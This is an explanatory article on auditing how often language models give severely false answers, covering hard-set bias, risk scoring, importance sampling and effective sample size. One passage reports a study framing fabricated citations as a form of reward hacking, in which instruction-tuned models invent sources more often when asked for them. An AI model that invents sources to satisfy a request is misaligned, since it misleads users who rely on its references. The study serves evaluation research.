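OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test in which a new model answers a very large random sample of past conversations. OpenAI says even this test can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and still uses targeted tests for rarer failures.

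### Does an improvement carry over to ordinary use?

An improvement on a hard set carries over in full if the new model cuts the error rate by the same proportion everywhere. Otherwise the result depends on where the errors are. Let s be each risk group's share of the old version's severe falsehoods in ordinary use, and r the proportion by which the new version cuts that group's rate. The overall cut is

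$$R=\sum_g s_g\,r_g$$

Suppose a new version halves the rate of severe falsehoods among high-risk queries and changes nothing else. High-risk queries account for two-thirds of the severe falsehoods in ordinary use, so the population rate falls by a third. In the sample that is 90% high-risk, they account for 99.9% of severe falsehoods, so the rate there falls by almost half. If the rate among medium-risk queries also doubled, the rate in that sample would still fall by almost half, but the total number of severe falsehoods in the log would fall only from 300 to 290.

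Choosing queries because an older model failed on them distorts the comparison further. Suppose the old and new versions each give severe falsehoods on 300 queries in the log, but only 150 of those queries are the same. If an auditor builds a hard set from the old version's 300 failures, the old version fails on all of them and the new one on 150, so the error rate appears to have halved even though the population rate hasn't changed. A set built from the new version's failures would instead make the old version's error rate appear to be half the new one's.

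Part of this effect can be luck, since a model may answer a query badly once and well the next time. Rerunning the old version removes that part by giving both versions a fresh attempt. It doesn't correct for the bias from queries that the old version reliably gets wrong and the new one gets right, because the set still leaves out the queries where the reverse is true.

In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi expects any new model to have a small edge on OpenAI's flagged conversations because of how they were selected. If most of the users were talking to GPT-5.4, the selection favours GPT-5.5 in a comparison between the two, but if most were using something older, both models benefit. OpenAI says only that the conversations came from users of "prior models". Because GPT-5.5 may have this edge, a 3% drop in the share of responses with an error is weak evidence that its responses became more reliable.

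Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested how well hard sets predict changes in production rates for nine kinds of forbidden content over three launches in the GPT-5 series. The hard sets correctly predicted whether the production rate would rise or fall in 16 of 27 cases, and in 7 of the 13 cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Three of the six misses among those 13 came from the extremism set, which could not show any improvement or decline because no model had failed on it. Having the new model answer a random sample of past conversations gave the right direction in 20 of the 27 cases and in 12 of the 13 with the larger changes.

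The launch of GPT-5.2 is the most useful for judging improvements, because the failure rate fell on every hard set that had any failures:

| Forbidden content | Hard-set failures, GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | Change | Production rate per 100,000 responses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 15.9% → 2.1% | −87% | 38.0 → 17.8 | −53% |
| Harassment | 29.4% → 19.0% | −35% | 70.4 → 56.0 | −20% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 16.3% → 7.7% | −53% | 23.6 → 13.2 | −44% |
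| Violent wrongdoing | 4.1% → 2.1% | −49% | 19.7 → 24.9 | +26% |
| Violence | 14.5% → 9.1% | −37% | 11.3 → 11.4 | +1% |
| Self-harm | 7.2% → 4.7% | −35% | 5.5 → 5.0 | −9% |
| Sexual content | 6.6% → 3.9% | −41% | 53.0 → 88.7 | +67% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 8.7% → 0.9% | −90% | 9.4 → 7.2 | −23% |
| Extremism | 0% → 0% | none | 2.0 → 0.8 | −60% |

In all eight categories where the error rate on the hard set improved, the production rate either fell by a smaller proportion or rose. The same happened in the two categories that improved on the hard set at the next launch, GPT-5.4. The selection effect would produce this pattern, but changes in what users asked could also have contributed.

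Williams and colleagues also tried to convert hard-set scores into production rates. For each category, they fitted a line on logarithmic scales to the scores and production rates of three earlier models, then used it to forecast the rate for GPT-5.4. The forecast for violence was close, at 12.1 per 100,000 responses against an actual 13.7. The forecast for sexual content was half the true rate, and the one for non-violent wrongdoing was about a sixteenth of it. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would repeat GPT-5.2's production rates was more accurate than the fitted line in five of the nine categories.

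The comparison is more encouraging for an October 2025 update to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, mental health failures fell by 89% on hard sets and by an estimated 65% in production. The corresponding reductions were 61% and 65% for self-harm, and 94% and 80% for emotional reliance on the chatbot. The hard sets overstated two of the three gains, but all three were also large in production.

The evidence on falsehoods is thinner. GPT-5.5 did somewhat better than GPT-5.4 on flagged conversations, but a test on representative prompts suggested that it invented facts more often. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details caused false alarms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise reports slightly fewer errors on flagged conversations and plays down an apparent rise in invented facts because the automated judge for that category is less precise. These results don't establish that ordinary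 accuracy got worse, but they don't support assuming that it improved as much as the hard sets suggest.

### What a reader would need to convert the figure

To turn a hard-set result into a population rate, a reader needs four things that developers seldom publish together. For Astra's flagged conversations, OpenAI's text provides little of this:

| Information | Why the conversion needs it | What OpenAI gives for Astra |
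|---|---|---|
| Query pool | It determines which use the result can describe | Conversations that users of earlier models had flagged, with no share of traffic |
| Selection probability of each query | It supplies the denominator of the importance weight | Not stated |
| Number of items | It limits how precise the result can be | Not stated |
| Severity standard | It separates dangerous errors from trivial ones | Any factual error counts |

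Even with all four, flagged conversations alone could give only a minimum for the population rate, because unflagged conversations had no chance of selection. Users also flag only the errors they notice. Someone who believes a false statement about a drug dose has no reason to report it, so the set may miss the falsehoods most likely to cause harm.

The auditor can use the sample that is 90% high-risk to estimate the rate for the whole log, because the auditor knows how it was drawn. The sample contains 4,500 of the 20,000 high-risk queries and 500 of the other 980,000, so each severe falsehood found among the high-risk queries represents about 4.4 in the log, and each one found elsewhere represents 1,960. The 45 found among the high-risk queries therefore represent an estimated 200 in the log, or 0.02% of all queries.

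The 500 checks outside the high-risk group would find no severe falsehoods 95% of the time. Even then, by the rule of three, there could be up to another 5,880 severe falsehoods there, so the population rate could be as high as 0.6%. To narrow that range, the auditor would have to move some of the 4,500 high-risk checks to the other groups, which would make the comparison on the hard queries less precise.

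## Which queries are most likely to produce false answers?

The running example divides logged queries into three risk groups using a risk score, a prediction of how likely each query's answer is to be severely false. If the score did no better than chance, all three groups would have the same rate of severe falsehoods, 0.03%, and sampling them unequally would give a noisier estimate than a plain random sample.

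Severe falsehoods are too rare for most experiments, so nearly all the evidence on what predicts errors concerns plain ones.

### Obscure subjects

Models make more mistakes about things that people seldom write about. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Much of that text follows patterns, which is why models rarely misspell words. But a person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that hasn't read it can only guess.

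Suppose the training text contains many statements of people's birthdays. Albert Einstein's appears many times, some people's once and most people's never. To estimate how often a new question will be about someone whose birthday never appears, Kalai and colleagues use a method devised by Alan Turing. They calculate the share of birthday statements that are about someone whose birthday is stated exactly once. If that share is 20%, about 20% of new questions will be about people whose birthdays are not in the text, and a guess at one of those birthdays will be wrong 364 times in 365.

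Pretraining also pushes a model towards calibration, which means that its probabilities match how often things occur in the text. A calibrated model therefore can't escape by saying "I don't know" far more often than the text does. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\; s-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

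where s is the share of one-offs, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and δ is the model's miscalibration. With a billion statements, perfect calibration and an s of 20%, the error rate is at least 19%.

The proof relies on the fact that any model that generates answers can also classify them as valid or invalid, by accepting those to which it assigns high probability. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate in generating is at least about twice the error rate in classifying. Where nothing in the training text distinguishes true birthdays from false ones, the model can't classify them reliably, so it must also make errors when generating them. The facts that appear once needn't be the ones the model gets wrong. It could memorise all of them and still make this many mistakes, because their number only indicates how much is missing from the training text.

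The theorem covers models straight after pretraining. Later training can teach a model to decline to answer, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for declining, which rewards guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, because it declined to answer the other 52%.

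Experiments had linked errors to a subject's popularity before this theory appeared. In 2023 Mallen and colleagues published PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, and found that models were unreliable on the less popular ones. A newer test suggests that the problem has changed. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models, without search, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the missing words. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking ordinary questions in two phrasings and in both directions ("Which band played first at this club?" and "Where did this band first play?").

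Google's Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. But it could directly recall only 63% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones. Rarity still predicts failure in strong models, though often because the model can't retrieve what it learned. These results may not apply to facts that never appeared on Wikipedia.

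Letting Gemini-3-Pro reason before answering raised its recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, which Calderon and colleagues point out narrows the gap between them. But the ratio of failure rates matters more for an auditor, and reasoning increased it from 2.4 to four. Without reasoning, the model failed on 37% of the rare facts and 15% of the popular ones. With reasoning, it failed on 17% and 4%.

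A model that can't recall a fact may decline to answer rather than state a falsehood. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on about 1,300 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. In the most obscure tier, the best models answered only 22–28% correctly. Of the questions they didn't get right in the three most obscure tiers, Google's smaller Gemma models answered 89–97% wrongly and declined the rest, while Anthropic's Claude models answered 3–28% wrongly. The figure was 98–99% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 but only 3–4% for the small versions of GPT-5. A score fitted to one model's errors could therefore be badly wrong for its successor.

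Page views are a convenient measure of obscurity. On 78 of Li's questions, page views had a correlation of 0.77 with the number of models that answered correctly. The number of languages in which Wikipedia covers the subject had a weaker correlation of 0.50, on a larger set.

A subject's popularity can be a poor guide to error, though, when the question is about a little-known detail. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), models matched medical terms to their codes in SNOMED CT, a catalogue of clinical concepts. How often a concept appeared in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries barely predicted whether a model would invent its code (correlation −0.04). One possible reason is that doctors constantly write the names of diseases but almost never their codes. Li found something similar for well-known places and institutions, where models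 were right about the name 73% of the time but about the founding or opening year only 47% of the time.

Invented names are an imperfect substitute for obscure real ones. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) asked models about more than 60,000 plausible terms that don't exist. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented terms correlated at 0.755 with the rate for rare real terms. But *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more likely to decline when a painting or research paper was made up than when it was real but little known. Fan, Delsad and colleagues suggest that real obscure items appear just often enough in the training text to encourage a guess. The two findings are compatible, since two rates can rise and fall together while one stays higher. They imply that an auditor worried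 about rarely prescribed drugs should ask models about real ones.

Queries in languages with little online text aren't necessarily more likely to produce false answers. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) estimated error rates in 30 languages for six families of open models. After adjusting for answer length, it found no correlation between a language's error rate and the amount of text it has online. The study used an automated detector to find errors, so this is weaker evidence than hand-checked answers would be.

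Web search makes models less likely to give false answers about obscure topics. HalluHard requires models to cite a source for each factual claim, and counts a claim as an error if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. Half of its research questions concern papers with 5 to 30 citations. Search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's error rate on the research questions from 84% to 30%. Jung and Gonen noticed that search also helps chatbots recognise invented terms, because it finds no matches. But a search for a rare real term may return a few poor matches, and the model can still fill in the rest incorrectly.

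### Dates, numbers and citations

For some questions, a guess looks just like a real answer. Li reports wrong-answer rates of 37–47% for founding years and below 1% for capital cities, and suggests that a model that doesn't decline to give a founding year will tend to give any plausible four-digit number. *FactNet* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on dates, relationships, quantities and places, and found that dates and relationships produced the most errors, which supports Li's point about dates. There is less evidence that questions about quantities, such as drug doses, are unusually risky.

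Citations have the same problem, since a made-up reference looks real until somebody looks it up. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web access to supply it. They searched four indexes for every title the models gave and found no matching paper for 55% of responses. Among the five models released in 2026, the share was still 35%.

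Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, at 10% of requests, but it declined 52% of requests, and 21% of the references it did supply were invented. When the cited paper was real, models usually got the journal and year right, but nearly half of the author lists were wrong, typically with a correct first author and invented co-authors.

Asking a model for sources is part of what causes it to fabricate them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to open models with and without a request for citations. The request sharply increased fabrication in models trained to follow instructions, but reduced it in most models that had only been pretrained. The difference between the two effects was 41.5 percentage points across 15 models. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the result. The models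 tested were much smaller than the leading ones, so the result may not apply to those. But auditors can easily detect requests for sources in a log, which makes such queries practical to oversample.

The rate of false answers also depends on the subject. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an earlier study in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression and 28–29% on less familiar disorders.

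Newer models may expose users to more fake references even when a smaller share of their references are fake. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares four pairs of older and newer Chinese models on research mathematics without internet access. The newer models cited so much more that fake references per response rose in all four pairs, although the fake share fell in one pair and stayed level in another. Training with search tools may have led them to cite routinely, even when the tools are missing.

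Completely invented sources become less common when search is switched on. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked more than 23,000 web addresses from ten systems, most of them from 2025. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses didn't work and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. Google's research agent, which averaged 113 links per question, had the highest rate.

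Models also misreport sources that exist. On HalluHard's research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28% to 6%, but even with search, the cited source did not support 52% of its claims. An auditor can automatically test every link in a log, as Rao and colleagues did, and treat dead links as a warning sign, but a working link is only weak evidence that the model described the page correctly.

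### Leading questions

Models often build on a false premise in a question. When Jung and Gonen asked six open models directly whether one of their invented terms existed, the models treated it as real 16% of the time. When they asked what the term meant, which presumes that it exists, the rate was 33%. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, the rates were 3% and 35%. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated invented events and creative works as real about 29% of the time with either question.

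Queries seem more likely to produce false answers when they state a false assumption firmly. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites a 2024 study of health questions in which models agreed with false claims more often when the user presupposed them more strongly.

In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) read 100 questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations and found that about 13 had a false premise. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 21%. Wang and colleagues expect it to be higher in medicine and law, where the people asking often know less.

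A model may not be good at finding these questions for the auditor. Given true and false premises about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of the false ones but also 67% of the true ones. If each query had one premise, and 13% of those premises were false, the model would flag 71% of the log. Of the flagged queries, 17% would have a false premise, only slightly more than the 13% in the whole log.

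Search didn't help on the cancer questions. On simpler questions built from a database of facts, Gemini 3 Flash with search rejected only 24% of the true premises and caught 94% of the false ones. At those rates it would flag a third of the log, and 37% of the flagged queries would have a false premise. That is a useful improvement on 13%, but the auditor is more worried about the cancer questions.

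### Signs of uncertainty in the model

The auditor can also ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree, because a model that is guessing may give a different answer each time. When Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Comparing the wording wouldn't work, because "5 mg" and "five milligrams" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy avoids this by comparing meanings. As *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the method, a second model checks whether each answer implies the other, and puts two answers in the same cluster if both do. If a share p of the answers falls into each cluster, the semantic entropy is

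$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

Suppose that of ten answers to a question about a dose, six are 5 mg, three are 10 mg and one is 50 mg. The entropy is 0.90, and the maximum, when all ten answers differ, is 2.30. If all ten answers are 50 mg, the entropy is zero, even if 50 mg is a dangerous overdose.

Consistent mistakes of this kind are common. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) examines queries that produced hallucinations in seven datasets. The repeated answers all had the same meaning for 39% of these queries in a set of ambiguous questions and for 99% in a set of financial summaries. The probabilities that the model gave to individual words helped identify some of these hallucinations. In six of the seven datasets, consistent hallucinated answers still had higher word-level uncertainty than correct ones. Neither word-level uncertainty nor differences in meaning between answers can catch an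 error that the model repeats confidently.

Another option is to compare answers from several models, but the models need to be sufficiently different. Li found that models built on the same base gave the same wrong answer on at least 30% of the rare facts used for comparison, while separately trained models did so on less than 10%.

Developers can also use a probe, a small classifier that learns to distinguish true answers from false ones using the model's activations, the numbers its internal layers produce as it processes text. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research showing that activations carry information about accuracy. But a probe trained on one kind of falsehood may not detect another. Naboulsi describes a study by Wen and colleagues in which a probe trained to detect intentionally misleading answers failed on answers that had become misleading as an unintended result of training.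 Outside auditors usually can't use probes because commercial developers don't share activations.

Web search could weaken all these signals. If ten attempts find the same mistaken web page, their answers may agree, and the model may copy the mistake without any sign of uncertainty.

### Likely mistakes and dangerous ones

A model may often get an obscure footballer's birth date wrong without hurting anyone. It may rarely get the dose of a common painkiller wrong, but one such mistake could put somebody in hospital. The probability of a severe falsehood has two parts:

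$$P(\text{severe falsehood}\mid x)=P(\text{false}\mid x)\times P(\text{severe}\mid \text{false},x)$$

The second part is the probability that an answer to query x, if false, is false in a way that could cause serious harm. The following figures are invented to show how the two parts combine:

| Query | Chance that the answer is false | Chance that a false answer is severe | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
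| Birth date of an obscure footballer | 19.4% | 0.001% | 0.0002% |
| Adult dose of a common painkiller | 0.8% | 20% | 0.16% |
| Dose of a rarely prescribed drug for a child | 10.7% | 30% | 3.2% |

A score that predicted only falsehood would rank the footballer question first, with 24 times the risk of the painkiller question. The combined score is about 800 times higher for the painkiller question than for the footballer question. A score based only on severity would give the two dose questions similar values, although one is twenty times as likely to produce a severe falsehood.

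Even a perfect predictor of falsehood would be of limited use for finding severe falsehoods. If 5% of the answers in the running example were false, it would flag 50,000 answers, including the 300 severe falsehoods. Only 0.6% of the flagged answers would be severe falsehoods, less than the 1% in the example's high-risk group.

Published error rates for medicine and law mostly measure how often errors occur, not how serious they are. With search, Claude Opus 4.5 made errors in 29% of the claims HalluHard checked on medical guidelines and 33% on legal questions. GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search made errors in 49% and 36%. Naboulsi cites rates of 17–33% for commercial legal research tools that look up cases before answering. HalluHard's judge marks only whether each claim is wrong, so a wrong publication date counts as much as a wrong dose. Its medical questions also resemble written exam questions,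 where a false answer is less likely to reach a patient.

Severity depends heavily on what the user will do with the answer. An invented court case does no harm in a pub quiz, but Rao and colleagues note that a court sanctioned a New York lawyer in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. A query's subject alone is a crude guide to severity. Many medical queries are harmless, while a wrong answer to a question about preserving food at home, which may not look medical, could cause botulism.

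### Scoring the whole log

The auditor needs a score for each of the million queries, so the score can use only information available without checking the answers. A program can look up page views for the query's main subject and detect whether the user asked for a date, a number or a source. The log may also show whether the model used search and how long the conversation had lasted. Fan and colleagues found more errors in later turns of conversations about law, medicine and research, partly because models repeated their own earlier mistakes.

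Evaluators can also use the logged answer, since reading it takes much less work than checking it. Answers that decline to give the information are usually safer, but they can still contain false claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which models had declined to answer about an invented term and found some other false claim in 11.

Next, the auditor has to use already checked answers, from an earlier log or a small pilot, to learn how these features relate to errors. A pilot of 500 random queries would cost $43,000 at Niwa and colleagues' figure of $86 an answer. If 5% of answers were false, the pilot would yield about 25 falsehoods, but on average only 0.15 severe ones. The auditor therefore has to learn the first part of the score from falsehoods of any severity and estimate severity separately.

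Twenty-five falsehoods aren't many to learn from, but automated fact-checkers could provide thousands more labels for about $0.49 an answer. Their mistakes matter less for the score than they would for the final count. The fact-checkers can still distort the score by labeling true but obscure claims false when they can't find evidence. Naboulsi's automated judge similarly began to classify real works as invented when its web searches deteriorated.

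A common way to combine the features is logistic regression, which multiplies the odds of a false answer by a factor for each feature. In the table above, the starting odds are 0.01, or one false answer for every hundred correct ones. An obscure subject multiplies them by 6, a request for an exact date or number by 4, and a very well-known subject by 0.2. Using search halves them. For the child's dose, which the model looked up, this gives

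$$\text{odds}=0.01\times 6\times 4\times 0.5=0.12,\qquad P(\text{false}\mid x)=\frac{0.12}{1.12}=10.7\%$$

The footballer's odds are 0.24, because the model didn't search, and the painkiller's are 0.008.

For the second part, a language model can read each query and its logged answer and judge whether a mistake could cause serious harm under the auditor's written standard. It can do this without information on whether the answer is wrong. People can judge a few hundred of the same cases to check whether the model's ratings are reasonable. Multiplying the child's 10.7% by a severity of 30% gives the score of 3.2%.

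Repeated answers are the most expensive feature. At a cent each, ten extra answers for all one million queries in the log would cost $100,000. The auditor could cut that to $20,000 by first scoring the log without them, then generating extra answers only for the 200,000 highest-scoring queries. The other 800,000 would keep their original scores, even if the model would have contradicted itself on some of them.

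The auditor should first test the score on checked answers that were not used to fit it. If the score works, answers with a predicted error rate of around 10% should be false about 10% of the time. The auditor then stops adjusting the score and uses it to sort the log into three risk groups. Cut-offs of 0.3% and 0.01%, for example, would put the child's dose in the high-risk group, the painkiller in the medium one and the footballer in the low one. The auditor must still draw some of the sample from the low-risk group, because even a good score will miss some severe falsehoods.

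## How is a risk score turned into sampling probabilities, and when does this backfire?

Once every query in the log has a risk score, the auditor has to decide how strongly to favour the high-scoring ones. For a yes-or-no outcome, the best rule is to sample in proportion to the square root of the risk, so that a query four times as likely to get a severely false answer is twice as likely to enter the sample. Sampling in proportion to the risk itself, the more obvious choice, is no more precise than random sampling.

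### The square-root rule

Let g(x) be the probability that the answer to query x contains a severe falsehood, given everything the auditor knows before checking it. The only part of the variance formula that depends on the proposal q is the sum of f(x)p(x)²/q(x). The auditor doesn't know f, but can replace it with its expected value, g, and choose q to minimise

$$V(q)=\sum_x \frac{g(x)\,p(x)^2}{q(x)}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_x q(x)=1$$

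Liu solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard way to minimise something under a constraint. Add η(Σq(x) − 1) to V and set the derivative with respect to each q(x) to zero:

$$-\frac{g(x)\,p(x)^2}{q(x)^2}+\eta=0\;\Rightarrow\; q(x)=\frac{p(x)\sqrt{g(x)}}{\sqrt{\eta}}\;\propto\; p(x)\sqrt{g(x)}$$

The first term is the rate at which the variance falls as query x gets more probability. At the best split, this rate is the same for every query, because otherwise the auditor could reduce the variance by moving probability from one query to another.

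In the running example, the rule gives the split used earlier:

| Risk group | Share of use, p | Severe-falsehood rate, g | √g | p√g | Share of draws | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.00200 | 22.6% | 1,130 |
| Medium | 0.18 | 0.0005 | 0.0224 | 0.00402 | 45.5% | 2,273 |
| Low | 0.80 | 0.0000125 | 0.0035 | 0.00283 | 31.9% | 1,597 |
| All | 1 | 0.0003 | | 0.00885 | 100% | 5,000 |

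A high-risk query is 800 times as likely as a low-risk one to get a severely false answer, but only 28 times as likely to be sampled. With this split, V is 0.0000784, the square of the fifth column's total. Random sampling gives a V of 0.0003, so its variance is 3.8 times as high.

To see why sampling in proportion to risk does no better than random sampling, suppose the auditor makes q proportional to p times g raised to some power a. Then

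$$V=\Bigl(\sum_x p(x)\,g(x)^{a}\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_x p(x)\,g(x)^{1-a}\Bigr)$$

With a = 0, which is random sampling, the first bracket is 1 and the second is μ. With a = 1, the brackets swap values and the product is still μ. The formula is symmetrical around a = ½, where it reaches its minimum. In the example, sampling in proportion to risk would mean 3,333 high-risk draws, 1,500 medium and only 167 low. More severe falsehoods would turn up, but a low-risk one would have a weight of 24, and this would cancel the gain. (Pinterest has nevertheless tested stronger tilting than the square root.)

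If the labeller gives severity scores, g becomes the expected squared severity. Suppose one query has a 10% chance of an error that scores 1 point, and another has a 1% chance of an error that scores 10. Both have an expected severity of 0.1, but their expected squared severities are 0.1 and 1. The second query should get about 3.2 times as many draws, because rare, severe errors add more variance than frequent, mild ones with the same expected severity.

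If the auditor instead estimates the rate within each group and then combines the groups, the best q is proportional to p√(g(1 − g)), as Liu notes. This rule favours groups where about half the answers are bad. At a rate of 1%, the two rules differ by half a percent, so the choice between them hardly matters for severe falsehoods.

### Calibrating the score

The rule assumes that g is calibrated, but only the ratios of g between queries have to be right, because multiplying every g by the same number leaves the split unchanged.

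The ratios between a classifier's raw scores often differ from the ratios between the true risks. Liu explains that developers often train classifiers on data with extra bad examples, because there would otherwise be too few to learn from, and the scores then reflect the training mix. Suppose a classifier was trained on equal numbers of severe falsehoods and acceptable answers. Severe falsehoods are far rarer in the log, so the auditor has to multiply the odds implied by each score by about 0.0003. A score of 0.97 becomes a risk of 1%, 0.625 becomes 0.05% and 0.04 becomes 0.00125%, which are the rates of the three groups in the example.

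An auditor who put the raw scores into the square-root rule would draw only 306 high-risk queries, 2,210 medium and 2,484 low. Moderate miscalibration like this would shrink the gain over random sampling from a 3.8-fold reduction in variance to a 2.5-fold one, but would not eliminate it.

A better source for g is a set of answers that labellers have already checked. If those answers come from an earlier audit that oversampled risky queries, each one needs its importance weight. Suppose the auditor uses the 5,000 checks above to estimate the risk for a merged group of medium- and low-risk queries. On average, the 3,870 checks in those two groups find 1.16 severe falsehoods, a raw rate of 0.030%. This is three times the merged group's true rate of 0.010%, because the earlier audit sampled the medium-risk queries more heavily than the low-risk ones.

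Liu describes two ways to turn past results into g. One sorts the scores into a few buckets and calculates the weighted error rate in each. The other fits a smooth curve, such as a logistic regression, which uses results at high scores to estimate the risk at low ones. The two methods differ most where past audits found no errors, because a bucket with no errors gets a g of zero and the square-root rule then gives it no draws.

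This mistake can perpetuate itself, because an audit that draws nothing from a group can't find the error that would show the zero was wrong. In the example, the 1,597 low-risk checks would find no severe falsehood 98% of the time, and the 2,273 medium-risk checks would find none 32% of the time. If both groups got a zero as a result, every later audit would sample only high-risk queries, and the estimated rate would settle at 0.020%.

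The auditor can merge an empty bucket with its neighbour, or count it as containing half a severe falsehood. Half a falsehood in 1,597 checks is a rate of 0.031%, about 25 times the true low-risk rate. With that estimate, 3,507 of the 5,000 draws would come from the low-risk group, but the variance would still be 2.3 times lower than with random sampling. Using fewer buckets also makes empty ones less common, and Liu cites a textbook recommendation to use no more than six or seven.

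Past results also go out of date. On YouTube, people who upload forbidden videos may learn to make ones that get low scores, so Liu suggests using only recent data or giving older results less influence. Results from a language model can also become outdated when a new version replaces it.

### A sample that looks precise and isn't

Suppose the auditor trusts the score too much and puts 90% of the draws in the high-risk group, 9% in the medium and 1% in the low. By the square-root rule, this split would be right if high-risk queries were 13 million times as likely as low-risk ones to get a severely false answer, but they are 800 times as likely.

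| Risk group | Draws | Importance weight | Severe falsehoods found, on average | What one find adds to the estimate | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4,500 | 0.022 | 45 | 0.0004 points | 0.5% |
| Medium | 450 | 2 | 0.225 | 0.04 points | 18% |
| Low | 50 | 80 | 0.0006 | 1.6 points | 81% |

The estimate is still right on average, but V is 0.00098, so the variance is 3.3 times that of random sampling. The standard error is 0.044 percentage points, about one and a half times the rate.

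The auditor usually can't see this in the results, because the rate the audit reports depends almost entirely on whether it finds anything outside the high-risk group:

| Severe falsehoods found outside the high-risk group | Chance | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.020% |
| One, in the medium group | 18% | 0.060% |
| Two or more, all in the medium group | 2% | 0.10% or more |
| At least one in the low group | 0.06% | 1.6% or more |

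In about four audits out of five, the labeller finds around 45 severe falsehoods, all in the high-risk group. They all have the same small weight, so the results look consistent, and the standard error calculated from the sample is 0.003 percentage points, one-fifteenth of its true value. The auditor reports a rate of 0.020% with a 95% interval from 0.014% to 0.026%, which excludes the true rate of 0.03%. Allowing for chance variation in the number of high-risk finds, about seven audits in ten would report an interval entirely below the true rate.

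Liu found a milder version of the problem in a simulation with 1,000 samples. When the draws from the low-risk bucket happened to include no bad items, the standard error calculated from the sample was on average 40% too small. Oversampling makes this more likely because it leaves fewer draws for groups where errors are scarce.

A larger sample helps only slowly, since the auditor would need about 67,000 draws with this split to have a 95% chance of finding even one medium-risk severe falsehood.

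The variance makes the typical estimate look worse than it is, however, because four-fifths of it comes from an event that occurs in one audit in 1,600. On average, the estimate from the 90/9/1 split is off by 0.016 percentage points, compared with 0.020 for random sampling. But the split's error is harder to notice, because the auditor gets 45 finds and a narrow interval around the wrong number, whereas random sampling gives one or two finds and an obviously uncertain result.

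### Effective sample size

Statisticians often summarise a weighted sample by its effective sample size, the size of an equally weighted sample that would be about as precise. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) traces the definition to a 1992 report by Kong. It multiplies the number of draws by the variance of an estimate from plain random sampling and divides by the variance of the weighted estimate. Since nobody knows the true variances, most software uses an approximation based only on the weights:

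$$\mathrm{ESS}_w=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The formula gives n, the number of draws, when all weights are equal, and a number near 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest. But f doesn't appear in the formula, so the result is the same whatever the auditor wants to estimate. *A principled stopping rule for importance sampling* (2021) calls this a critical flaw, and *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* points out that the same weighted sample can be suitable for estimating one quantity and disastrous for another.

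In the running example, the approximation is badly wrong:

| Design, with 5,000 draws | Effective sample size from the weights alone | True effective sample size for severe falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Square-root split | 2,400 | 19,000 |
| 90/9/1 split | 78 | 1,500 |

The square-root split makes the sample worth almost four times as much, although a calculation based on the weights alone would show that it loses half the sample. The figure of 2,400 is more relevant to a quantity unrelated to risk, such as average answer length, because the auditor has shifted draws away from the low-risk queries that make up most ordinary use.

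The auditor could instead estimate the true effective sample size from the results, by putting the estimated rate and the sample's own variance into Kong's definition. In the typical 90/9/1 audit, this gives about 227,000, but the true value is 1,500. The weights-only figure of 78 is also wrong, but it is at least a sign that a few draws have enormous weights, and the auditor can calculate it before anyone checks an answer.

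### How many draws are enough?

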